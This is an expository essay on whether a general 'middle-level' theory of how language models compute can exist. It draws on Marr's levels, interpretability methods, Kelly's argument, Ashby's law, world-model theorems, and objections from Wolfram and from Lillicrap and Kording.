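# Can there be a middle-level theory of how language models compute?

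## Levels of explanation and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its makers choose the task they train it on and the arithmetic it performs, but not the methods it uses to solve the task, which form during training. Researchers have proposed explanations of some of these methods for particular behaviours in particular models. Whether a general theory could cover them is a question for philosophy of science and cognitive science as much as for computer science. Discussion of it starts from a distinction between kinds of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr drew for the study of vision.

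### Marr's three levels

Marr (1982) held that a complete understanding of any information-processing device has three levels, which he introduced with the example of a supermarket cash register.

The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper pays for them together or in two groups. In Marr's account these expectations define addition, so we can tell what the machine should compute without looking inside it.

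The algorithmic level covers which representations the device uses and which procedure it applies to them. Most cash registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when a column exceeds nine. The choice of representation affects which tasks are easy. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult.

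The implementation level describes the physical system that carries out the procedure. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same steps for carrying digits as a cash register made of wires and transistors.

Marr stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely. For example, a device could add 47 and 38 by columns, adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, for an answer of 85. It could also start at 47 and count up by one 38 times. The two procedures give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers, so an observer who knows only that the device adds can't tell which one it is using.

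Other evidence can distinguish the counting procedure from the column procedure. If 38 becomes 380, counting takes ten times as many steps, while the column procedure needs only one more column. The procedures also produce different mistakes, since a forgotten carry gives 75 and a skipped count gives 84. Marr used this kind of evidence himself. He and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio concluded from experiments on human perception that the brain did not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, and that their second was roughly right. They did not change their theory of what the brain was computing.

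### Inside a language model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model gives each possible next token a probability. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs again.

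In the first and longest stage of training, pretraining, the model reads text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "all", a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of about 0.82, while a probability of 0.9 would give about 0.11. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its arithmetic, by gradient descent. It calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and nudges each one in the direction that lowers it. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Later stages train the same network to follow instructions, give responses that people prefer and solve problems whose answers a program can check.

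The standard network design for language models is the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is any list of numbers that the network computes at one point while processing an input. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed once training ends.

Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the vector that leaves a layer is the one that entered plus whatever the layer contributed. Layers contain two kinds of working part:

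- Attention heads move information between positions. A head scores the current position and the earlier ones for relevance, then brings in a mixture of what it reads there, weighted by those scores. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal if "baseball" appeared earlier.
- A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies again and adds the outcome to the stream.

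After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare each residual stream to a computer's addressable memory, with each head reading from and writing to a small part of it.

Heads and MLPs are parts of a language model's architecture. To describe what a trained model does with them, researchers use two further concepts, features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations, such as the text being in French or the subject of the sentence being plural. The network often encodes a feature as a direction, which means that a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections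 that together carry out one behaviour.

Observation alone is a weak guide to either, since a vector can contain information that no later part of the network uses, so researchers also intervene on the network. In the simplest method, ablation, they remove a part, for example by setting its output to zero, and measure which behaviour suffers. A large drop in performance shows that the part mattered, but not what it contributed. Millière and Buckner add that networks commonly spread one concept over many units and use one unit for many concepts, so removing a part disturbs more than the intended target.

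Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, is more delicate. Millière and Buckner explain it with two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is", for which the model outputs "Paris", and saves all the activations. The experimenter then runs "The capital of Germany is", for which it outputs "Berlin", and runs that prompt again with one component's activation replaced by the saved value from the French prompt. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carried information on which the answer depends. Repeating the swap for each component in turn maps where in the network the behaviour comes from.

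### What the objective and the architecture leave open

Two of Marr's levels look easy to describe for a language model. At the computational level, pretraining trains the model to predict the next token. At the implementation level, chips multiply matrices in the order the software specifies. Keller and Eisenmann accept both points but observe that people still fail to predict many of the models' capabilities from the objective, the data and the architecture.

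A good prediction for the next word of "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" is "sat". A model could predict this from stored statistics, having seen "sat" follow "cat" many times in training. Or it could search the present text for an earlier "cat", find the word that came after it and repeat that word. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to "sat", so either procedure can achieve a low loss on this text. But if the text is "The wug zoped on the mat. The wug", only the search would predict "zoped", because no stored statistic connects two invented words. A large body of training text contains many unfamiliar names, so reducing the loss pushes the model towards something like the search. There are many ways to search, though, just as there are many ways to add, and those that give the same probabilities on every text have the same loss.

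The training objective can still help predict a model's behaviour. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe a case where researchers analysed next-token prediction and predicted that models would perform better when the right answer is common text than when it is rare, even on tasks where this should make no difference. Tests confirmed the prediction, but it was only about behaviour, and several procedures could produce that behaviour.

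The architecture does not close the gap either. Millière and Buckner point to RASP, a programming language whose programs can be compiled into transformer weights. Different programs give different weights in the same kind of network, so knowing that a system is a transformer does not reveal its procedure, just as knowing the make of a computer does not reveal its software. The weights determine everything the network does, but Millière and Buckner say that writing out the whole network as one enormous mathematical function would be useless for explaining what it does in a given context.

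Researchers who apply Marr's scheme to neural networks disagree about where its levels divide. Ku and colleagues list circuits and activation patching under implementation and look to behavioural experiments for the algorithm, while Millière and Buckner say that research on circuits targets the algorithmic level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) takes a position in between, treating such research as strongest on implementation and able in principle to reach the algorithm. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), Hamrick and Mohamed put the choice of network architecture under implementation for a game-playing system and under algorithm for an image-recognition network, and they expect some readers to sort things differently. Much of the disagreement concerns how a finding is worded. The same two heads may be described in terms of implementation ("These two heads have large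 weights between them") or algorithm ("The model finds the earlier occurrence of the word and repeats what followed it").

### Middle-level theory

A correct description of one algorithm in one model would fill the gap for that behaviour and that model, but a theory would have to do more. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly argues that the evidence already warrants a "middle-level theory", meaning an account of why the training objective produces the internal organisation it does and how that organisation produces the behaviour. This is broader than Marr's algorithmic level, which covers only the representations and the procedure.

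In a footnote, Kelly distinguishes this sense of "middle" from an older one in sociology. Merton (1949), in *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range*, wanted theories broader than the working hypotheses of daily research but narrower than a system explaining all of social life. One of his examples is relative deprivation, the idea that people judge their losses by comparison with others, so a family hit hard by a disaster may feel less deprived if its neighbours fared worse. Merton's "middle" refers to how much a theory covers, while Kelly's refers to a level between what training requires and what the model does. A theory could be middle in both senses if, for example, it explained only how transformers repeat material from earlier in a text.

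A theory would let researchers predict things that a description would not. If they establish that one model solves the "wug" sentence by search, they have described an algorithm. With a theory, they could explain which features of the text, architecture and training make a search procedure arise, and predict roughly when in training it should appear and under which conditions a model would end up with something else. The theory would then apply to models that nobody has examined yet.

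Biology offers a partial precedent. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, discuss design principles, which are patterns of organisation that give the same result in mechanisms built from different parts. In one such pattern, common in gene regulatory networks, two components inhibit each other. Computer models show that under a broad range of conditions this arrangement works as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal has fallen well below that level. The principle holds whatever the two components are. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that without such principles, investigators would have to analyse and simulate every mechanism separately. A design principle explains how an organisation produces behaviour, but does not by itself explain why evolution arrived at that organisation.

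For language models, the missing half concerns training. An engineer chose the cash register's procedure, and Marr could explain such a choice by efficiency, robustness or the available hardware. A language model's procedure comes from gradient descent instead. Poggio later argued for adding learning to Marr's scheme as a separate level, and Hamrick and Mohamed mention this among the possible revisions.

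### Existence, identification and generality

The prospects for a middle-level theory depend on whether a language model contains a definite algorithm, whether feasible experiments can identify it, and whether different models' algorithms have anything in common. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. A model might contain a definite algorithm that no feasible experiment could identify, or researchers might identify the algorithm in every model they examined and find that the models had nothing in common.

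The question of existence is whether models contain algorithms at all, meaning procedures that someone could state far more briefly than the weights and that still hold for new inputs. Suppose a researcher claims that certain heads carry out the search in the "wug" sentence. Removing them should spoil the prediction of "zoped" and leave predictions that need no search largely intact. The same should be true for invented words that weren't used to find the heads. If the effects of removal varied from sentence to sentence in ways that no rule short of the full weights could capture, that would count against the claim.

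The problem of identification is whether evidence can single out the algorithm a model uses. In the swap between France and Germany, the patched component might hold the country or might already hold the answer, "Paris". Copying the same activation into a run on "The currency of Japan is" would help to distinguish these possibilities, because the output should shift towards "euro" if the component holds the country and towards "Paris" if it holds the answer. A mathematical proof that several algorithms would pass every possible swap would show that swaps alone can never distinguish them.

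A general theory would explain the algorithms of many models with common principles. The natural way to test for such principles is to train several networks from different random starting weights, in different sizes and on different text, and look for the same procedure in each. Finding it in models that share an architecture and much of their training text would be weaker evidence than finding it in models that share neither. A harder test than either comparison would be to predict a network's procedure from its training data and architecture before anyone examined its internals.

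## The argument that a theory is needed and what it must explain

Journalists and engineers often describe language models as pattern-matching engines. Kelly's case for a middle-level theory starts from this phrase. Kelly accepts it as a description of the training objective but objects to its use as a description of the trained system, comparing it to calling a river "just gravity acting on water". Gravity does move the water, but that does not explain why the river carved one valley rather than another. The preprint, which Kelly released in May 2026, does not number its premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

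1. "Pattern matching" names what training rewards, which belongs to Marr's computational level.
2. An objective does not determine the internal organisation of a system that satisfies it. Nobody designed that organisation, so nobody can look it up in a specification.
3. Experiments have found organisation inside language models, such as circuits and features, that plays a causal part in what the models do.
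4. Three general accounts of what a language model is are in circulation, and each leaves out something essential.
5. An adequate account would connect the objective, the organisation and the behaviour, and no existing account does.
6. The evidence therefore mandates a middle-level theory.

### Three accounts of what a language model is

In the sequence-model account, a language model maps text to probabilities for the next token, and its abilities come from its scale and the statistics of its training data. This explains why losses fall predictably as models, data and computing power grow, and why models are more accurate when the correct answer is common in text. In an example from Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, which is rarer in text. Kelly objects that the account has no terms for what forms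 inside the network, such as induction heads, the attention heads that carry out the kind of search in the "wug" example.

The circuit account treats a model as a bundle of learned algorithms. It explains particular behaviours, but Kelly compares a full catalogue of circuits to a list of an engine's parts, which does not explain how the engine runs. The quasi-cognitive account starts from behaviour that resembles human reasoning, such as drawing analogies, and treats the model as a new kind of representational system. It provides no mechanism and does not easily explain why an ability that looks robust can disappear when someone rewords the question.

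Kelly adds that supporters of the three accounts mostly agree on the facts but differ over where explanation should start. If so, a person could accept all three accounts at once. That person would still lack an explanation of how the accounts connect, and Kelly's case depends on whether those connections follow general principles.

### More than next-token prediction

An earlier paper, *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024), makes part of the same case with two arguments, one from function and one from explanation.

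The three philosophers' argument from function starts from the observation that nobody calls a language model "just a number cruncher", although all it does is arithmetic. They explain this by saying that its developers optimised the arithmetic for predicting tokens, which gave it that function. Functions can also change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but it remains a water displacer because its makers developed it for that purpose and, as far as the three philosophers can tell, never reworked the basic product for its new use. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

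This conclusion is about what a model is for, which belongs to Marr's computational level. Two models could both have the function of answering questions but use different algorithms to do it. Under this argument, a model that has only been pretrained is also still just a next-token predictor, yet the most detailed circuit Kelly cites comes from GPT-2 Small, which is such a model.

The argument from explanation is closer to Kelly's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the "just next token" view to the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which natural selection acts only on genes. Some genetic elements spread by copying themselves while disrupting the genome that carries them, and biologists cannot explain the resulting conflict without also looking at selection on the whole genome. The philosophers argue that, similarly, picking one token after another is how a model assembles a paragraph but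 does not explain the paragraph's structure. They imagine two models, one that answers questions about baseball and one that gives baking advice. Next-token prediction alone cannot explain why the baseball model is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. But the training data can, and defenders of the sequence-model account always cite the data along with the objective.

They propose that a model also does "token network mapping", meaning that it learns a network of associations among tokens. This points to the algorithmic level but doesn't describe a particular procedure. The blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise calls the emphasis on next-token prediction "a confusion of levels", and adds that people predict sense data at the same levels where AI predicts tokens. If that is right, the complaint about levels applies equally to brains, so it gives no special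 reason to expect a theory of language models as a class.

### Where the middle level lies

Kelly claims that researchers have yet to characterise the algorithmic level properly, but whether they have depends on which findings belong to it. Ku and colleagues assign sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into features, to the implementation level along with circuits. They compare work on a network's units to neuroscience, where researchers record from cells and intervene on them, rather than to psychology, where researchers infer mental representations from errors, reaction times and judgements of similarity. They concede that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels.

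Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, place the same work one level higher, at Marr's algorithmic level. They hold that research on features studies a model's representations and research on circuits studies its algorithms, which together make up that level. Without such research, they argue, Marr's scheme applies to a trained network only trivially, because the representations are just the activation vectors and the algorithm is just the full sequence of arithmetic operations. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls the scheme a leaky abstraction for language models and describes drawing its boundaries as "a choice that needs to be argued for".

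In the preprint, Kelly describes computation over concepts as a transformation of vectors "at the implementation level", but later concludes from the same research that the algorithmic level exists and that "its structure is geometric".

How to interpret Kelly's evidence depends on which view is right. If Ku and colleagues are right, the circuit findings concern how models implement their procedures, and evidence about the procedures themselves has to come largely from behaviour. If Davies and Khakzar are right, researchers have been describing parts of the algorithmic level for years but lack a theory that covers those parts.

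Researchers have to state what would count as the same algorithm in two models before they can use a difference in circuitry as evidence against a general theory. For example, two models might both repeat words from earlier in a text, but use attention heads that sit in different layers and connect differently. Their implementations differ, but their algorithm may be the same, just as column addition is the same whether a person does it with a pencil or a computer does it with transistors.

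### From internal structure to a general theory

Even if the experiments Kelly cites do describe algorithms, they are mainly evidence that such algorithms exist. Kelly's conclusion also requires general principles that cover them. A large company's payroll software has internal structure too, and an engineer can predict the effect of altering a module. But if the software grew through decades of patches, the best explanation of each module may be its own history, with no principle covering them all. Kelly's main examples come from a handful of models, and Kelly describes current circuit analyses as "partial and model-specific".

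"Mandated" could mean only that the evidence gives theorists something to explain. That does follow, but there could still be no general explanation to find.

Kelly compares the project to the work of Sadi Carnot, the French engineer who established what a theory of heat engines would have to explain, decades before physicists had statistical mechanics. But Carnot also found that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends on the temperatures it works between, whether it runs on steam or air, which was a good reason to expect a theory that covered all engines. The nearest equivalent in Kelly's preprint is that models improve regularly with scale, which concerns their performance, not their internal organisation. A comparable result for the middle level would be a regularity in how models compute that held across architectures and training texts.

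### The four requirements

Kelly lists four things a middle-level theory must explain. Kelly does not say what would count as failing to explain them, but each one suggests tests.

**Richness of representation.** The theory must explain why next-token prediction produces so many features, including some that no annotator labelled, such as one for passages in which something is being corrected. It should predict from the training text and architecture which distinctions a network will encode, and in what form, before anyone examines the network. For instance, it might predict which features would disappear if developers removed all dates from the training text. The theory would fail if networks with the same architecture, text and loss encoded different distinctions and it could not explain why. It would be empty if it predicted only that any text produces many features.

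Kelly calls the composition of local mechanisms arguably the central open problem in the field, and asks for a principle that covers both the cases where mechanisms combine well and the cases where they don't. Suppose researchers understand how a model recalls capital cities and how it translates into French. A theory of composition would let them predict, without running the model, whether it can give the capital of the United Kingdom in French and which rewordings of the request would make it fail. The theory would also have to make such predictions for new pairs of circuits.

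**Use of representations in output.** A network may not use all the information it contains, so researchers intervene on a representation to test whether the network uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues on a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When the experimenters fixed its value at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, positive text. This shows that the network uses the representation. Kelly wants the theory to explain how, and under what conditions. The theory would succeed if it predicted which representations affect the output in which contexts, and fail if the same intervention worked on some prompts but not others and the theory could not distinguish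 them.

**Sudden emergence in training.** Kelly's main example is induction heads, which form abruptly early in training, at the same time as the model suddenly gets better at using earlier parts of a text. A successful theory would predict roughly when this happens and which changes to the data would delay or prevent it. A theory that would fit a gradual change equally well would not explain why the change is abrupt.

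In Kelly's judgement, the sequence-model account meets none of these requirements. The circuit account partly meets the requirements on use and emergence and is intended to meet the one on composition, while the quasi-cognitive account addresses richness and use only loosely.

### The law of requisite variety

To explain richness, Kelly turns to W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns regulators, which are devices that hold some quantity steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does. Variety here means the number of distinguishable states, which one can measure in bits. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as:

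V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses and V(E) the variety of the outcomes. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as insulation does in a house. Suppose each of eight disturbances needs its own response, and the regulator has only four responses. V(D) is then 3 bits and V(R) is 2 bits, so without buffering at least 1 bit of variety remains, and the outcome will vary between at least two states. Keeping the outcome constant would take eight responses.

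Kelly applies the law to language models. Human language carries the enormous variety of human knowledge and social life, so a system that predicts it with little error must be able to accommodate the distinctions it encodes. Gradient descent penalises a network that fails to do so, and Kelly concludes that rich internal representations are a necessary result of training on varied text. Kelly acknowledges that the law sets only a lower bound on variety and does not determine which structures will develop.

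The bound on variety, in Ashby's sense, is very low. Even an untrained network with random weights produces a different activation vector for almost every text, so it already has a great deal of variety. A lookup table with an entry for every context would have all the variety required. But the theory must explain why trained networks have the features they do, and counting states cannot distinguish a trained network from a random one or from a table.

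It is also doubtful that a law about regulators covers a predictor. Principia Cybernetica describes regulation as preventing variety from passing from the environment into the system, and calls this "the opposite of information transmission". A predictor needs to preserve the distinctions in a text, since they affect what comes next. Prediction can be treated as regulation if each context is a disturbance and the model's prediction is the response that keeps the error small, but then the variety that matters is the variety of the predictions. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) likewise states the law in terms of a regulator's output, so any internal organisation that gave the right outputs would satisfy it. Principia Cybernetica also gives a looser version that suits Kelly better, on which a system can model something only if it has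 enough internal variety to represent it, but this is still a claim about the quantity of variety.

Regulators can also be very simple. Principia Cybernetica gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of flypaper, which keeps the number of flies in a room near zero without tracking any of them.

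### Theorems about agents and predictors

In 1970 Conant and Ashby made the stronger claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that their theorem establishes this only for good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the "model" could be a rule that assigns the same action to every state.

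Richens and colleagues prove a more informative theorem. They consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent observes the state fully and receives goals that consist of up to n steps. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most:

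√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot succeeds by pressing a left button if the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or a right button if it opens more than k times. As k rises, a competent robot switches from the right button to the left at about 70, so we can estimate the probability from the switching point without looking inside the robot. If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.07.

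Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment.

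This is stronger support than Ashby's law, because a model that predicts the effects of actions is much more than a large number of states. But the theorem covers agents that pursue goals over several steps, and pretraining scores a model on one token at a time. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities if it aims only at the immediate result of its next action. That result does not carry over to language models either, because a language model outputs probabilities, whereas an agent outputs only a choice. In an environment made of text, those probabilities already are the model of what comes next, so researchers would learn nothing new by recovering them.

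The theorem applies better to a language model that acts in the world. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that next-token prediction can implement a policy over actions when a program lets the model use tools and feeds the results back to it as text. Even then, the theorem is about information in the agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues stress that it does not show whether the agent uses a world model to plan. Two agents that always made the same choices would encode the same world model in this sense, whatever procedures they used, so the theorem does not determine what an agent does at the algorithmic level.

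*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if some test can distinguish a model's next k tokens from real text, then the model's loss on single tokens can be reduced. Training a model to predict one token at a time therefore also favors models whose longer passages resemble real text.

This supports the first half of Kelly's argument about richness, which goes from the objective to what a model's output must be like. The second half, which goes from the output to the model's internal organisation, needs a further assumption. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. A proof of the second half would have to rule out such tables, for example by assuming that the network is too small to store one.

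### Representational compression

A limit on size makes compression necessary, and Kelly proposes compression as the basis for a theory. Prediction and data compression are mathematically equivalent. A program can use a model's probabilities to compress text, storing a token with probability p in about −log₂ p bits. In the earlier example, "all" would take about 1.2 bits at a probability of 0.44 and 0.15 bits at 0.9, so a lower loss means a smaller file. Kelly cites Delétang and colleagues (2024), who found that language models trained mainly on text could compress images and audio at rates competitive with tools made for the purpose.

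Kelly claims that language models perform "representational compression", meaning that they encode the conceptual structure that language carries, such as distinctions between concepts and the relations among them, as well as the statistics of the tokens. Data compression can be measured by file size, but Kelly gives no measure for conceptual structure. Without one, it is hard to say how much of that structure a model has compressed or whether one model has compressed it better than another.

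The proposal would be more valuable if it predicted something that its rivals did not. Kelly cites as evidence the finding that models represent geographic location as directions in their activations. But Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so the sequence-model account can explain the finding too. They propose that researchers call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input data would produce it. Kelly's evidence would be stronger if it passed this test.

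A more demanding test would compare two models with the same loss on the same text. If representational compression implies that both encode the same conceptual structure, it makes a risky prediction that does not follow from the results on data compression. If one could instead rely on a huge store of phrases, a theory would have to explain which models compress concepts. Kelly does not commit to either answer.

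Kelly's most developed consequence concerns the status of a model's output. A model can reproduce the form of a citation without the link to a source that gives a citation its authority, so Kelly calls such outputs "epistemically ambiguous artifacts". Invented references fit this description, but someone who thought that models only continue text in likely ways would also expect them.

Kelly claims only partial success against the four requirements. To explain composition, Kelly proposes that compressed structures interact in the residual stream, but calls this "a beginning rather than a theory". To explain use, Kelly describes outputs as the product of "structured traversal" through the compressed representations, but leaves open when that process is stable. Kelly suggests that abrupt changes may happen when a model finds a more efficient compression, but says the proposal does not yet adequately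 address emergence. Kelly presents only richness as met without such a qualification, arguing that a model must have representational structure to predict text that has it. Kelly again supports this with Ashby's law, but the law gives no reason to expect one set of features over another.

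## Arguments that such a theory is impossible or not worth seeking

Kelly's argument does not settle whether the organisation inside language models follows any general principles. Some researchers expect to find none, or none that a person could understand. Others accept that there are patterns, but doubt that concepts can describe them exactly, that one theory should cover them all, or that the search is worth the effort.

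### Computational irreducibility

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram (2024) argues that training finds some complicated computation that happens to give the right outputs, rather than building mechanisms of the kind an engineer would design. He bases this on computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a thousand steps is to do roughly the work of a thousand steps. A planet's orbit is not irreducible, because we can use a formula to calculate the planet's position a year from now without working through the days in between. A process can be irreducible even when the rule for each step is simple and fully known.

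Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than language models. One is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour in steps, each according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With three colours, a rule has 27 entries, one for each possible combination of the three cells' colours. Wolfram wanted a rule under which a pattern that started from one cell would die out after exactly 40 steps. He began with a blank rule, changed one entry at random, discarded the change if it took the lifetime further from 40, and repeated. Different runs produced different rules that worked, but he could find no clear mechanical procedure in any of them.

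In another system, each cell could follow either of two rules at each step, and the choice of rules corresponded to a network's weights. Wolfram could reach a target lifetime by manually placing a single instance of the second rule in the right spot. Random changes also reached the target, but usually with a much messier arrangement. He compares the result to a wall built from whatever stones are lying around. The wall's pattern depends on the available stones, and no overarching theory explains it. He concludes that nobody should expect a general narrative explanation of what trained systems do, and that forcing them to be understandable would probably make them much less powerful.

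However, the search method affected the results in Wolfram's own experiments. When he tested every possible change at each step and made the best one, starting from a uniform arrangement, he got what he calls a "mechanical" solution to the lifetime task. Gradient descent also follows the steepest improvement, so random mutation may be a poor guide to what gradient descent finds. But when Wolfram had the system learn a mathematical function, the steepest-improvement search usually got stuck.

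The task also matters, because a target of 40 steps offers a learner little structure to exploit, whereas text is full of regularities. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that a network generalises by using regularities in its data, and that internal structure forms as it learns to do so. It equates structure with compressibility, which means that the process generating some observations can be described in fewer bits than the observations themselves. The search in the "wug" example is compact in this sense, but a description of a whole network might still be far too long to read. A description one-tenth as long as the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would contain about 40 billion numbers.

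Wolfram allows for what he calls a loophole. Every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist. The pressure and temperature of a gas, for example, obey simple laws even though nobody can follow every molecule. He expects large trained networks to have such pockets too, and points to the smooth curves in plots of performance during training. But he doubts that these pockets will concern anything people want to know. Brain waves recorded from the scalp can likewise be regular without revealing what the person is thinking. A middle-level theory needs a pocket that includes representations and procedures.

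### Knowledge that does not compress

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give a different reason for doubt: the world itself is complicated. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go. A few rules help, but many less important ones also matter, and people who write Go manuals have largely failed to distil the game. Lillicrap and Kording expect a system that can do many human tasks to be even harder to compress. They report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people cannot understand the compressed versions either.

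They conclude that where nobody can describe the environment compactly, no compact mid-level model of the brain's computation can do the brain's task. The same conclusion would apply to language models. They also reject the comparison with gases, because gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They advise researchers to study learning rules, architectures and objectives instead, since these fit into a few pages of code.

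Lillicrap and Kording set a high standard for success. They want an "intermediate language" in which a programmer could write a strong Go player without training it. But a theory can explain a system even if it doesn't enable anyone to build it. Biologists, for example, can explain how selection changes a population without being able to write a working genome.

Their argument is also stronger for facts than for procedures. No principle would let anyone derive the facts in their example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children and clowns. But a model might use the same procedure to retrieve facts about balloons and bicycles, just as a reader uses alphabetical order to find any entry in an encyclopaedia. A theory could describe that procedure without listing the facts, which come from the training data. Go is a harder case because the long tail seems to be part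 of the skill itself. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of what a language model does is retrieving facts by a shared procedure, and how much is more like playing Go.

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) suggests looking for a description between the training recipe and the full list of weights. Only certain sets of weights let a network classify images well, and these sets may share properties that are easy to state briefly.

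### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case for optimism. They argue that a theory of training is already emerging and call it learning mechanics, after the branch of physics that explains how forces move objects. In training, the gradient acts as the force that moves the network's weights. They accept that the process is complex but point out that researchers know the equations that change the weights and can record every weight and activation along the way.

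One of their examples concerns the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it rises on either side of a low point. Suppose the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature s, and a weight is at distance x from the bottom. The slope there is sx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weight to:

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

Each step moves the weight closer to the bottom if the curvature s is less than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. If s is greater, the step overshoots so far that the weight ends up further away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.1, this happens when the curvature is above 20. At a curvature of 25, each step leaves the weight on the opposite side of the bottom, 1.5 times as far away as before.

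This calculation suggests that training should break down if the curvature exceeds 2/η. Researchers trained three kinds of network on a set of small images at several learning rates, using all the images at every step. In each case the greatest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value while the loss continued to fall. Theorists later explained that the curvature stops rising because real loss surfaces are not perfect bowls, and when the weights start to oscillate, the oscillation pushes them towards flatter regions. No one has yet explained quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

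This is what Wolfram calls a pocket of reducibility. It holds for networks with different designs, and we can predict it without following individual weights.

Simon and colleagues set seven standards for the finished theory. It should start from the basic equations of training, make quantitative statements, and be testable by simple, repeatable experiments. It should cover training, internal representations and final weights together, and be simple enough to give insight. It should also be useful to engineers and explicit about where it stops working. They do not want it to describe everything, because a theory that detailed would be as complex as what it describes.

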